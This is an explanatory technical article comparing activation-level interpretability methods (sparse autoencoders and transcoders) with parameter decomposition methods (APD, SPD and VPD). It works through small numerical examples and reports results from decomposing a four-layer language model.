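# Comparing activation-level and parameter-level explanations of neural networks

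## What activations and weights are, and why each can be explained

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its output by examining the numbers inside it. Some of these numbers are weights, also called parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The others are activations, which the network computes anew for each input using its weights. Some methods explain a network by breaking its activations into simpler parts, and others by breaking up its weights. Researchers have now applied both kinds of method to the same language model, which raises the question of how to tell which explanation is better.

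### How a language model turns text into a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small transformer whose sizes make a convenient example. It has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and a vector of 768 numbers for each. The vector at every token position passes through four layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they speak of a layer "reading from" the stream and "writing to" it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe one layer as two additions:

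h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and h″ is the stream as it leaves. (The formulas omit a step that rescales the numbers.) At any depth, the stream therefore equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), this additive structure is why a researcher can examine one layer's contribution without interpreting the whole network at once.

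Attention moves information between token positions. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel (six in the example model). Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then computes a score by taking the dot product of the query at one position and the key at an earlier position, and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head sums the values in proportion to those shares, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

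The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, computing W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ from its input h. In the example model, the matrix W₁ turns 768 numbers into 3,072, the function σ acts on each of these separately, and W₂ turns them back into 768. The terms b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets. Each of the 3,072 intermediate entries is a neuron. The function σ is called the nonlinearity, and a common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinearity, the MLP could only multiply its input by a single matrix and add an offset.

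After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The example model reaches a loss of 2.71. With natural logarithms, this is a typical probability of about 1 in 15 for the right token.

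A related measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two whole probability distributions P and Q. It is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all tokens, and it equals zero only when P and Q are identical. Researchers use both measures to judge an explanation that stands in for part of a network, and they can give different results. Suppose the network gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the stand-in gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. If the first token comes next, the cross-entropy is 0.36 in both cases, so by that measure the stand-in matches the network perfectly. The KL divergence is 0.07, because the stand-in swaps the probabilities of the other two tokens.

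### Numbers that change and numbers that stay

A small matrix shows the difference between activations and weights. Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the incoming activation is (1, 0). Multiplying each row by the input and summing gives 2×1 + 0×0 = 2 and 1×1 + 3×0 = 1, so the outgoing activation is (2, 1). The input (3, −1) gives (6, 0). Changing the input changes the activations but not the four weights in W.

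The same matrix W can also show how weights break into parts. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. It takes the amount of the input that lies along the row's direction and outputs that amount along the column's direction. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, usually in many ways. Split A writes W as the column (2, 1) times the row (1, 0), plus the column (0, 3) times the row (0, 1). Split B uses the column (1, 0) times the row (2, 0), plus the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 3). Both sums equal W exactly, but each piece of split A depends on only one input, while the second piece of split B depends on both.

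| Input | Output of W | Split A, piece by piece | Split B, piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) + (0, 0) | (2, 0) + (0, 1) |
| (3, −1) | (6, 0) | (6, 3) + (0, −3) | (6, 0) + (0, 0) |

A researcher can test whether a piece matters on a given input by ablating it, which means removing it (usually by setting it to zero), and measuring what changes. Ablating the second piece of split A does nothing on the input (1, 0), but on (3, −1) it changes the output from (6, 0) to (6, 3). An explanation is sparse when only a few of its parts are active on any one input. By that standard, split A suits a network whose activations mostly resemble (1, 0), and split B suits one whose activations mostly resemble (3, −1). W alone does not determine which split is better. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) makes the same point about real networks, where a weight matrix admits many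 decompositions and the weights alone do not show which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses on the activations that occur in practice.

### Why neurons and attention heads make poor parts

A transformer is hard to explain neuron by neuron and head by head because these parts rarely do only one thing each. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A label for it would have to list unrelated topics, and someone who knew only that the neuron was active could not tell which of them was present.

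Attention heads have the same problem. Some have a recognisable job. Induction heads, for instance, raise the probability of "Potter" after "Harry" when "Harry Potter" has already occurred in the text. But He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, note that the heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also handle acronyms and copying. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates how common such multi-task heads are in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. The researchers looked at the ten learned features each head contributed to most, and in only 14 heads were all ten closely related. They conclude that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. The figure depends on human judgement of what counts as related, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have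 missed some single-purpose heads. They also checked one head without relying on learned features. They wrote test texts for two different tasks and ablated each head in its layer in turn. Removing that head affected the cross-entropy loss most on both tasks.

A single job can also be spread over several heads, as it was for about a quarter of the attention units that He and colleagues extracted. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues trained, one head in an early layer gives most of its attention to the preceding token, so it would normally be called a "previous token head". Other heads in the layer do some of the same work. When the researchers removed the interaction between one rank-one piece of the query weights and one of the key weights, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Someone studying those heads one at a time would have found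 several partial mechanisms instead of the one they shared.

There is no particular reason to expect each of the 768 numbers in the residual stream to mean something on its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could apply an arbitrary invertible transformation to such a space, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has different individual coordinates. There is somewhat more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

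### Superposition

The leading explanation for why neurons mix topics is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features occurred often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

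Representing five features in two dimensions causes interference. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31 as well. This works while features occur one at a time. If the two features on either side of a third occur together, the absent one registers 0.62 and the two that are present only 0.19 each. Rare features seldom occur together, so the arrangement can still be useful. Interference is also easier to limit in larger spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

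It is less certain how far this applies to large language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although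 nothing is in superposition.

The case for looking beyond neurons does not depend on what causes the mixing, because researchers can observe it without knowing the cause. Superposition adds a reason to allow more parts than there are dimensions.

### Two sets of learned parts for one model

To explain activations, researchers learn a long list of directions and write each activation as a sum of a few of them. Bricken and colleagues learned 4,096 directions for a layer of 512 neurons in the version they studied most closely. Transcoders learn sparse parts that reproduce a layer's output from its input. To explain weights, researchers write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, of which any given input needs only a few. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, VPD, does this and allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

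Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of VPD's authors work, argues for studying weights. Its *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares studying activations alone to trying to understand a program from its runtime variables without its source code. Although the company has an interest in the argument, activations alone do leave a gap, because finding a feature for "Paris" in them doesn't reveal which weights produced it or which weights use it later. Reading the weight matrix directly doesn't settle this either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the connection strength between two features, calculated by passing their directions through the weights, includes a contribution from every other feature whose direction overlaps with theirs. For one feature in a language model, some of this interference was as large as some of the intended connections.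 Studying weights alone also leaves a gap, because a piece of a matrix doesn't show which features it acts on.

Suppose a team has a transcoder and a weight decomposition of the same model and wants to know which explains it better. The model would have to be fairly small, because published weight decompositions reach only about 100 million parameters. The team would probably begin by comparing how many parts of each explanation are active per token and how much the cross-entropy loss rises when the explanation replaces the network's own computation. But Bushnaq and colleagues concede that no "straightforward apples-to-apples comparison" exists between a part of a transcoder and a part of a weight decomposition. The loss of their own decomposition also ranged from 2.72 to 3.02, against 2.71 for the original model, depending on how they switched off the parts that an input did not need.

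Bricken and colleagues give criteria for a useful breakdown of activations, which apply reasonably well to weights too. A person should be able to say when each part is active and how changing it affects later computation, and the two accounts should fit together. The parts should also cover a substantial share of what the layer does, as measured by the loss. To choose between two explanations, a team needs this information for the same stretch of the network, with explanations of similar size. It also needs to know how much each method's results vary between training runs and what task the comparison is for. Given the same results, an engineer who wants to flag inputs about a certain topic could reasonably pick a different method from one who wants to edit the weights behind a certain behaviour.

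## How each kind of method produces its explanation

Both kinds of method find their parts by training. An activation-level method trains a new, sparse network to reproduce some of the original network's activations, while a parameter-level method learns how to split the original weights. The parts each method finds depend on what its loss function penalises as well as on the original network.

### Sparse autoencoders

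A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from z. The conversion is the encoder and the rebuilding is the decoder:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. The latent's row in the matrix E is the direction it reads, and its column in D is the direction it writes. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets b and c to minimise

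‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

Suppose an SAE has three latents with encoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), each with an offset of −1. For the activation (3, 1), the encoder computes 3 − 1 = 2, 1 − 1 = 0 and −3 − 1 = −4, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. If the first latent's decoder direction is (1.4, 0.3) and the decoder's offset is zero, the reconstruction is (2.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20, and with λ = 0.1 the sparsity penalty adds another 0.20. The SAE explains this activation as the first latent being active with strength 2. To interpret that latent, a researcher collects texts on which it is active and looks for what they share.

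### Transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the network computes the next one. A transcoder is meant to describe that step. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that the two differ only in their training target. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP and has to produce the MLP's output, so its loss is

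‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. If the MLP turns (3, 1) into (0, 2), for example, the active latent might write (0, 0.9) and so contribute (0, 1.8). The latent then works like a rule: when the input lies far enough along (1, 0), add something along (0, 1).

Rules of this kind are easy to connect across layers. Suppose latent i in one transcoder has activation zᵢ and writes the direction dᵢ, while latent j in a later transcoder reads the direction eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j at the same token is zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ). The dot product is the same for every input, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model. No such fixed number connects the latents of SAEs on either side of an MLP, because the path between them runs through many neurons whose responses depend on the rest of the input.

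Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar calculation to interpret a transcoder latent for the first MLP of GPT-2 small from weights alone. They took the dot product of the latent's input direction with every token's initial vector. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish. Calculations like these are exact for the transcoder, but their accuracy for the network depends on how closely the transcoder approximates it.

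The transcoders so far are per-layer transcoders (PLTs), each of which writes to a single layer. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reads at one layer, but it has a separate write direction for that layer and for every later one. The reconstruction of the third MLP's output is therefore a sum over the latents of three layers:

ŷ₃ = D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃ + c₃

Here z₁ holds the activations of the latents that read at layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the directions they write to layer 3. If a network builds up the same feature over several layers, one CLT latent can represent the whole process, while PLTs would need a latent in each layer. The usual loss for a CLT sums the reconstruction errors of all the layers.

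### Setting the number of active latents

Training with the penalty λ‖z‖₁ tends to shrink activations below the values that reconstruct best, because smaller activations reduce the penalty. In the SAE example above, lowering the active latent from 2 to 1.9 would save 0.01 of penalty. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, instead use the TopK function, which keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs no sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

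TopK gives a comma as many active latents as a rare technical term. BatchTopK instead fixes the total for a batch of tokens. With k = 16 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 16,000 largest values across the batch, so one token may have 5 active latents and another 40. Bushnaq and colleagues used BatchTopK for the PLTs and CLTs they compared with VPD. They trained versions with k from 8 to 64 and with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents.

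### The replacement model and the leftover error

Researchers test how well transcoders explain a model's behaviour by building a replacement model, in which transcoders replace MLPs and everything else stays the same. Dunefsky and colleagues measure the original model's cross-entropy loss on a large sample of text, swap one MLP for its transcoder, and record how much the loss rises. Bushnaq and colleagues swap all four MLPs of their test model at once. Both leave the attention layers unchanged, so the transcoders don't explain those layers.

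A transcoder's reconstruction error, MLP(x) − TC(x), is the part of the MLP's output that it fails to reproduce. Paulo and colleagues describe this error as "dark matter" that may contain features no latent captures. Some of it comes from sparsity. While the same 32 latents stay active, a change in the input can move the transcoder's output in at most 32 independent directions, but the MLP's output can usually move in many more. To compensate, they added a matrix, called a skip connection, that maps the input directly to the output. In a 160-million-parameter model, with 32 of 32,768 latents active, this cut the rise in cross-entropy loss from 1.23% to 0.73%. The drawback is that the matrix is large and active on every input, and they left its interpretation to future work.

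A small error does not show that the transcoder computes its output the way the MLP does. The transcoder usually has far more units than the MLP and a different nonlinearity, so it can carry out computations that the MLP could not. Bushnaq and colleagues, who are making the case for their own method, argue that a replacement model may therefore learn a different internal structure. They want an explanation to have mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that it computes the output the way the network does as well as giving the same answer.

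### APD: components as large as the network

Parameter decomposition keeps the network's architecture and splits its weights into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). The paper's example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights behind this fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but together they form one component. Removing that component changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact and should change nothing on all other inputs.

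APD treats all the weights of a network as one vector and writes it as a sum of components, each a vector of the same length. Training combines three losses. A faithfulness loss penalises the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. (Dunefsky and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, to mean how well a transcoder matches the MLP's output.) A minimality loss trains a few components to reproduce the network's output on each input. A simplicity loss penalises active components whose matrices have high rank, because a matrix that needs many rank-one pieces probably performs several functions.

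APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, and treats the highest-scoring components in each batch as active. It then runs the network with only those components and compares the result with the original output.

Braun and colleagues reported that APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small error, but it had serious practical problems. Each component needs as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 components of a 67-million-parameter model would contain 670 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on how many components the researchers allowed to be active, and nobody would know the right number in advance for a real model. Finally, a gradient only measures the effect of a very small change. If a softmax gives nearly all its weight to one token, the gradient is close to zero even where removing a component would change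 the output a lot.

### SPD: small pieces and random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed each of these problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A subcomponent of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers, 768 for the direction it reads and 768 for the direction it writes, while the full matrix has 589,824. Subcomponents are already as simple as a matrix can be, so SPD drops the simplicity loss. Researchers can later group subcomponents that are active together into larger components.

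SPD also replaces both the gradient estimates and the fixed number of active parts. For each subcomponent, a very small neural network predicts a causal importance g, from 0 to 1, which indicates how necessary the subcomponent is on the current input. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and trains the resulting network to give the original output. The lower g is, the more the subcomponent can be weakened, and at g = 0 it can lose any share of its strength. Another loss pushes every g towards zero, so the small network should predict a high value only where removing the subcomponent would damage the output.

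SPD did better than APD on toy models. In the superposition model from the previous section, which stores five features in two dimensions, SPD found one subcomponent for each feature. These subcomponents pointed in the correct direction and had 99% of the correct length on average, while APD's components had only about 90% of the correct length. SPD also decomposed a three-layer network on which APD had failed, although its results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed.

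APD and SPD disagreed about another toy model, which has to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 input features with only 50 neurons. Both methods split the neurons' input matrix into 100 parts, one for each feature. APD split the output matrix the same way, but SPD found 50 parts that were all active together, which amounts to a single undivided map. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen number of active components. The APD paper had counted this model as a success, so researchers evidently understood the true mechanisms less well than they had thought, even in a toy model.

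### Does the sum constraint leave SPD with nothing to do?

A reader of the SPD paper objected that its faithfulness loss, which forces the parts to sum exactly to the network's weights, defeats the purpose of the method. The reader argued that if a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the parts that handle those features should add up to more than the weights, because the same weights serve several features at once. According to the reader, SPD could then produce either no more parts than an ordinary basis has vectors or the whole matrix undivided.

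The five features in two dimensions show how the problem arises. Suppose a layer passes its input on unchanged, so its matrix is the identity. If each feature gets a rank-one piece that reads and writes that feature's direction, the five pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity. Dividing each piece by 2.5 fixes the sum, but then each passes on only 40% of its own feature, and the other pieces must supply the rest. When the SPD researchers inserted such a layer into this toy model, SPD split it into two pieces, not five, and both were active on nearly every input.

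An SPD author replied that this result is correct, because the layer applies one linear map to all its inputs and splitting the map by feature would add distinctions that the network does not make. SPD usually does split a matrix when a nonlinearity follows it and treats different inputs differently. The reader answered that no nonlinearity directly follows the matrix leading out of an MLP, so SPD would leave a large part of every transformer unexplained. The author expected that networks often do use this matrix as a single map, since reading out each result separately would add a lot of noise, and wanted SPD to show this where it happens. The author also agreed that the toy model with 50 neurons was a weaker test than the team had hoped.

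The exchange left open whether the output matrices of a real language model would split into separate parts at all. VPD, released in April 2026, provides some evidence on this. (Another method from 2026, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition, or ASPD, learns activation features and weight components together.)

### VPD step by step

VPD begins by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder:

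W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each v is a direction that a subcomponent reads, and each u is the direction it writes. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact from the start, whereas SPD only trained the sum to be close. Δ can have any rank, so it could hide a complicated computation. VPD therefore penalises Δ's size and fixes its causal importance at zero, which means the network must work without it.

A single transformer now predicts all the causal importances together. At each token position, it takes the activations entering every matrix that VPD decomposes, 27,648 numbers in total, and outputs one value for each subcomponent. Unlike the language model, it can use later tokens, which helps because a key computed at one position may matter only if a later token attends to it. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

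Next, VPD turns each importance value g into a mask m, the number by which it multiplies the subcomponent:

m = g + (1 − g)r

The number r lies between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always has the mask 1, one with g = 0.4 can have any mask from 0.4 to 1, and one with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The masks differ between token positions, so in effect the network uses different weights at each position. VPD runs the network with the masked weights and measures the KL divergence between its output and the original output.

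In an ideal decomposition, this divergence would be close to zero for every choice of r. Testing every choice is impossible, so VPD, like SPD, draws r at random. But because r contains tens of thousands of independently drawn values, about half the total strength of the unneeded subcomponents nearly always remains, and training rarely tests the network with most of that strength removed. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training on random masks alone, other choices of r could do much more damage than the random ones.

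VPD therefore adds adversarial masks. A second optimiser adjusts r to maximise the divergence, while the main one adjusts the subcomponents and importances to keep it small. In a run without these masks, the decomposed model did noticeably worse when r was small, which is when most of the unneeded weight is missing.

An adversary that could tune r to each text would be too strict a test, because it could do damage on any text even if the decomposition were good. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each add or subtract 0.01 from some quantity at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.1, which may be harmless, but an adversary that removed only the negative ones would shift it by about 0.5. To prevent such tuning, VPD carries the values of r over from one training batch to the next and updates them only three times per batch. During evaluation, the adversary must use one set of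 values for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find masks that do damage in general.

### The penalties and the full loss

Without a further constraint, the importance network could give every subcomponent the value 1. An importance penalty prevents this by summing gᵖ over all the subcomponents at each position. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty when p = 2, but about 0.40 when p = 0.4. The penalty is therefore weak on small values early in training and later pushes them to zero.

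The importance penalty cannot separate two mechanisms that share a rank-one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some pieces seemed to have one function when the activation pointed along the direction they read and an unrelated function when it pointed the opposite way. Splitting such a piece in two does not lower the penalty, because one of the halves is active whenever the original was.

A frequency penalty favors the split. If s is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over a batch, this penalty is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s), which grows slightly faster than s. Ignoring the constant factor, the penalty is 4 × log₂5, or about 9.3, for one subcomponent with s = 4, and 2 × 2 × log₂3, or about 6.3, for two subcomponents with s = 2 each. The researchers give a theoretical argument for the logarithm, based on how precisely one would have to store a frequently used part, but they chose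 this form largely because it worked in their experiments.

The full VPD loss adds five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under adversarial masks | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Causal importance above zero | 0.0002 |
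| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Mean squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The last coefficient is so large because the entries of Δ are tiny, with a mean square of 0.0000024 at the end of training. The terms for adversarial masks and frequency are the main additions to SPD, and they also make VPD harder to set up. The researchers list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. The importance coefficient and the learning rates of the two optimisers need the most tuning.

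### Why unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues show with a counterexample that a worthless decomposition can pass a test that removes all the unneeded components at once and checks that the output stays the same. For every text x in the training data, their decomposition has a component that reproduces the network's output on x, with an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other text. One last component equals the network's weights minus all the other components, and its importance is 0 everywhere.

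The components now sum exactly to the weights, and each text needs only one of them to get a perfect output. But the decomposition is a lookup table of the training data. One could build it without examining how the network works, and it would not apply to new text.

A network with a single weight of 3 shows how the stricter test exposes the trick. For two inputs, the lookup table has two components of 3 and a last one of 3 − 6 = −3. On the first input, only the first component is important:

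| Components left in | Effective weight | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | Yes |
| First, second and last | 3 | Yes |
| First and second | 6 | No |
| First and last | 0 | No |

Removing all the unneeded components works, and so does keeping them all, but removing only one does not, and VPD's masks include such cases. To pass the test, VPD would have to assign these components high importance, which the penalties discourage. A larger set of narrow components has the same weakness, so the researchers also expect the rule to limit feature splitting.

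The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the network on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without that property, researchers could correctly explain the network on thousands of individual texts and still be unable to merge those explanations into one of the whole network.

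The researchers saw this difference when they examined how their model predicts ">" at the end of "< u, v >". With only the importance values as masks, 14 subcomponents were enough for the prediction, but the same 14 failed completely under adversarial masks. They still showed some central steps of the computation, which involved many more pieces.

VPD only partly meets its own standard. Its output stays roughly similar to the original model's after 20 steps of adversarial search but not after 160. The researchers don't know how much robustness explanations need to combine properly, and a piece that interferes but does no harm could fail a perfect test. They suggest judging a decomposition by the removals someone would realistically want to make when studying or editing the model.

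### The language model that VPD decomposed

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the four-layer transformer described in the previous section. It has about 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table of token vectors. Each layer has six matrices, four in attention and two in the MLP. VPD decomposed all 24 matrices but not the token vectors. The decomposition took 400,000 training steps, or about 13 billion tokens at the stated batch size.

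The researchers allowed 9,728 subcomponents in each layer, or 38,912 in total. They call a subcomponent "alive" if its average causal importance is above one in a million, and 9,972 were alive. At a typical token position, about 205 of these, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero.

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Active per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
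| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The number of live subcomponents depends on how "live" is defined. When the researchers instead counted subcomponents active at least once per million tokens, they got between 6,500 and 7,000 in several runs.

Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. One subcomponent of a key matrix in layer 1 is active on the word "it", and one subcomponent of a value matrix in the same layer is active on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Others are needed almost everywhere, such as the query and key subcomponents behind the attention to recent tokens, which were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. VPD can also group subcomponents from different matrices into components, by merging those that are often important together if this shortens the overall description. The researchers seldom used this grouping because they found most single subcomponents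 understandable, and they did not tune it carefully.

These results also bear on the objection to SPD, because VPD split the output matrix of the layer 2 MLP. At least six of the matrix's subcomponents are active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and have little or no activity elsewhere. So a parameter-level method can split such a matrix, at least with VPD's frequency penalty, which favours splitting. This answers the reader's worry about output matrices, but it also counts against the author's expectation that networks mostly use them as single maps.

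The numbers provide less evidence about whether VPD finds more parts than a matrix has dimensions. Each matrix has about 415 live subcomponents on average, well below the 768 that an ordinary basis would need. Some matrices may have more than 768, but the totals for each layer do not show whether any do.

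## Write down what each explanation claims

Before comparing scores, a team should write each explanation's claim as one sentence about the network. For an SAE latent, the sentence is "this information is present here". For a VPD subcomponent, it is "the network's output here depends on this part of its weights". Either claim can be true without the other. A layer's activations may contain the information that a text is in French even if no later computation uses it. Conversely, at almost every position, the network's output depends on the subcomponents that implement attention to recent tokens, whatever the text is about.

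Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should always start by naming the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and the interventions that would measure it. In one of their examples, a language model's activations at some layer predict whether it will refuse a request. Researchers can therefore decode refusal from that layer, but changing the activations there might not change whether the model refuses, because something in an earlier layer may affect both.

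An SAE shows only what one can recover from the activations. VPD's importance values provide evidence about interventions, but only the ones VPD tries.

Neither kind of evidence shows that a method has found the only correct parts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without a known correct answer, nobody can check whether the latents of an SAE or a transcoder are genuine features or side effects of the reconstruction. VPD has the same problem on a real language model. Its penalties are stand-ins for simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to believe they chose the best ones.

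Transcoders fall between SAEs and VPD, because they describe a computation but use newly learned weights to do so.

| | SAE | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of one part | This information is present here | This rule accounts for some of the MLP's output here | The network needs this part of its weights here |
| Object it splits | An activation | The map from an MLP's input to its output | The weight matrices |
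| Scope of one part | One place in the network | One MLP, or several for a CLT | One matrix, with an importance that depends on the final output |
| Meaning of "active" | The latent passes a threshold or is among the largest | The same | The predicted importance is above zero |
| Meaning of "remove" | Subtract what the latent writes from the activation | Subtract what the latent writes from the MLP's output | Multiply the rank-one matrix by zero and run the network again |
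| What is left over | An error that differs for every input | The same | A fixed matrix Δ, which makes the sum exact |

### "Active", "remove" and "left over"

Braun and colleagues contrast two meanings of "active" when describing their method, APD. A transcoder latent is active when its input passes a threshold, while a parameter component is active when it affects the output. Both rules have to deal with interference between overlapping directions, but at different points in the computation.

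The activation and the encoder are enough to tell whether a latent is active, but for a piece of the weights one also has to know what happens downstream. In the pentagon of five features, suppose one feature is present with strength 1. A latent for a neighbouring feature receives 0.31 of interference and stays inactive if its threshold is higher. A piece of the weights that reads the neighbour's direction has no threshold, so it receives the 0.31 and passes a signal on. It counts as inactive only because a later ReLU with a negative offset erases the result. Without that offset, the same piece could be important on the same input.

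Even within VPD, "active" has two meanings. Besides causal importance, Bushnaq and colleagues use a local measure called subcomponent activation:

a = ‖u‖ × (v · x)

A subcomponent's activation can be measured as the amount of the input x that lies along the direction it reads, multiplied by the length of the vector it writes. A subcomponent can score high on this measure and still have low importance, because others may cancel its effect later. Superposition makes such cases common. A count of active subcomponents therefore means little without a definition of "active".

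To remove a latent, a researcher has to choose a replacement value, such as zero, its average or its value on another text. Removing a piece of the weights doesn't require choosing a replacement activation, which Bushnaq and colleagues count as an advantage. But multiplying a piece by zero also sets its contribution to zero, so the method has a built-in reference value. This could matter for a piece that contributes about the same amount on every input, because the network may never have run without that amount.

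Braun and colleagues argue that a transcoder with a finite number of latents will always have some error. One reason is that it sums simple functions to imitate a layer that may use quite different ones, such as a softmax. In VPD, the parts sum exactly to the model's weights, but the sparse explanation uses masks to weaken some of those parts, which changes the model's output.

### One dictionary, two ways to split the weights

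The two kinds of explanation can differ even for a two-by-two matrix. Let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so that it adds the two input numbers and writes the sum to the first output. Suppose the only inputs are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), and the activation dictionary has one latent for each axis.

W is already a rank-one matrix, the column (1, 0) times the row (1, 1). We can keep it whole or split it into two pieces, the same column times the row (1, 0) and the same column times the row (0, 1). Both versions sum exactly to W. We assume the rest of the network is sensitive to any change in W's output.

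| Input | Active latents | Output of W | Needed if W stays whole | Needed if W is split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | First | (3, 0) | The whole piece | First piece |
| (0, 3) | Second | (3, 0) | The whole piece | Second piece |
| (3, 3) | Both | (6, 0) | The whole piece | Both pieces |

Both versions also pass the test of removing unneeded pieces in any combination. On (3, 0), for example, the second piece reads zero, so removing any amount of it has no effect. The choice between the versions therefore depends on VPD's importance and frequency penalties.

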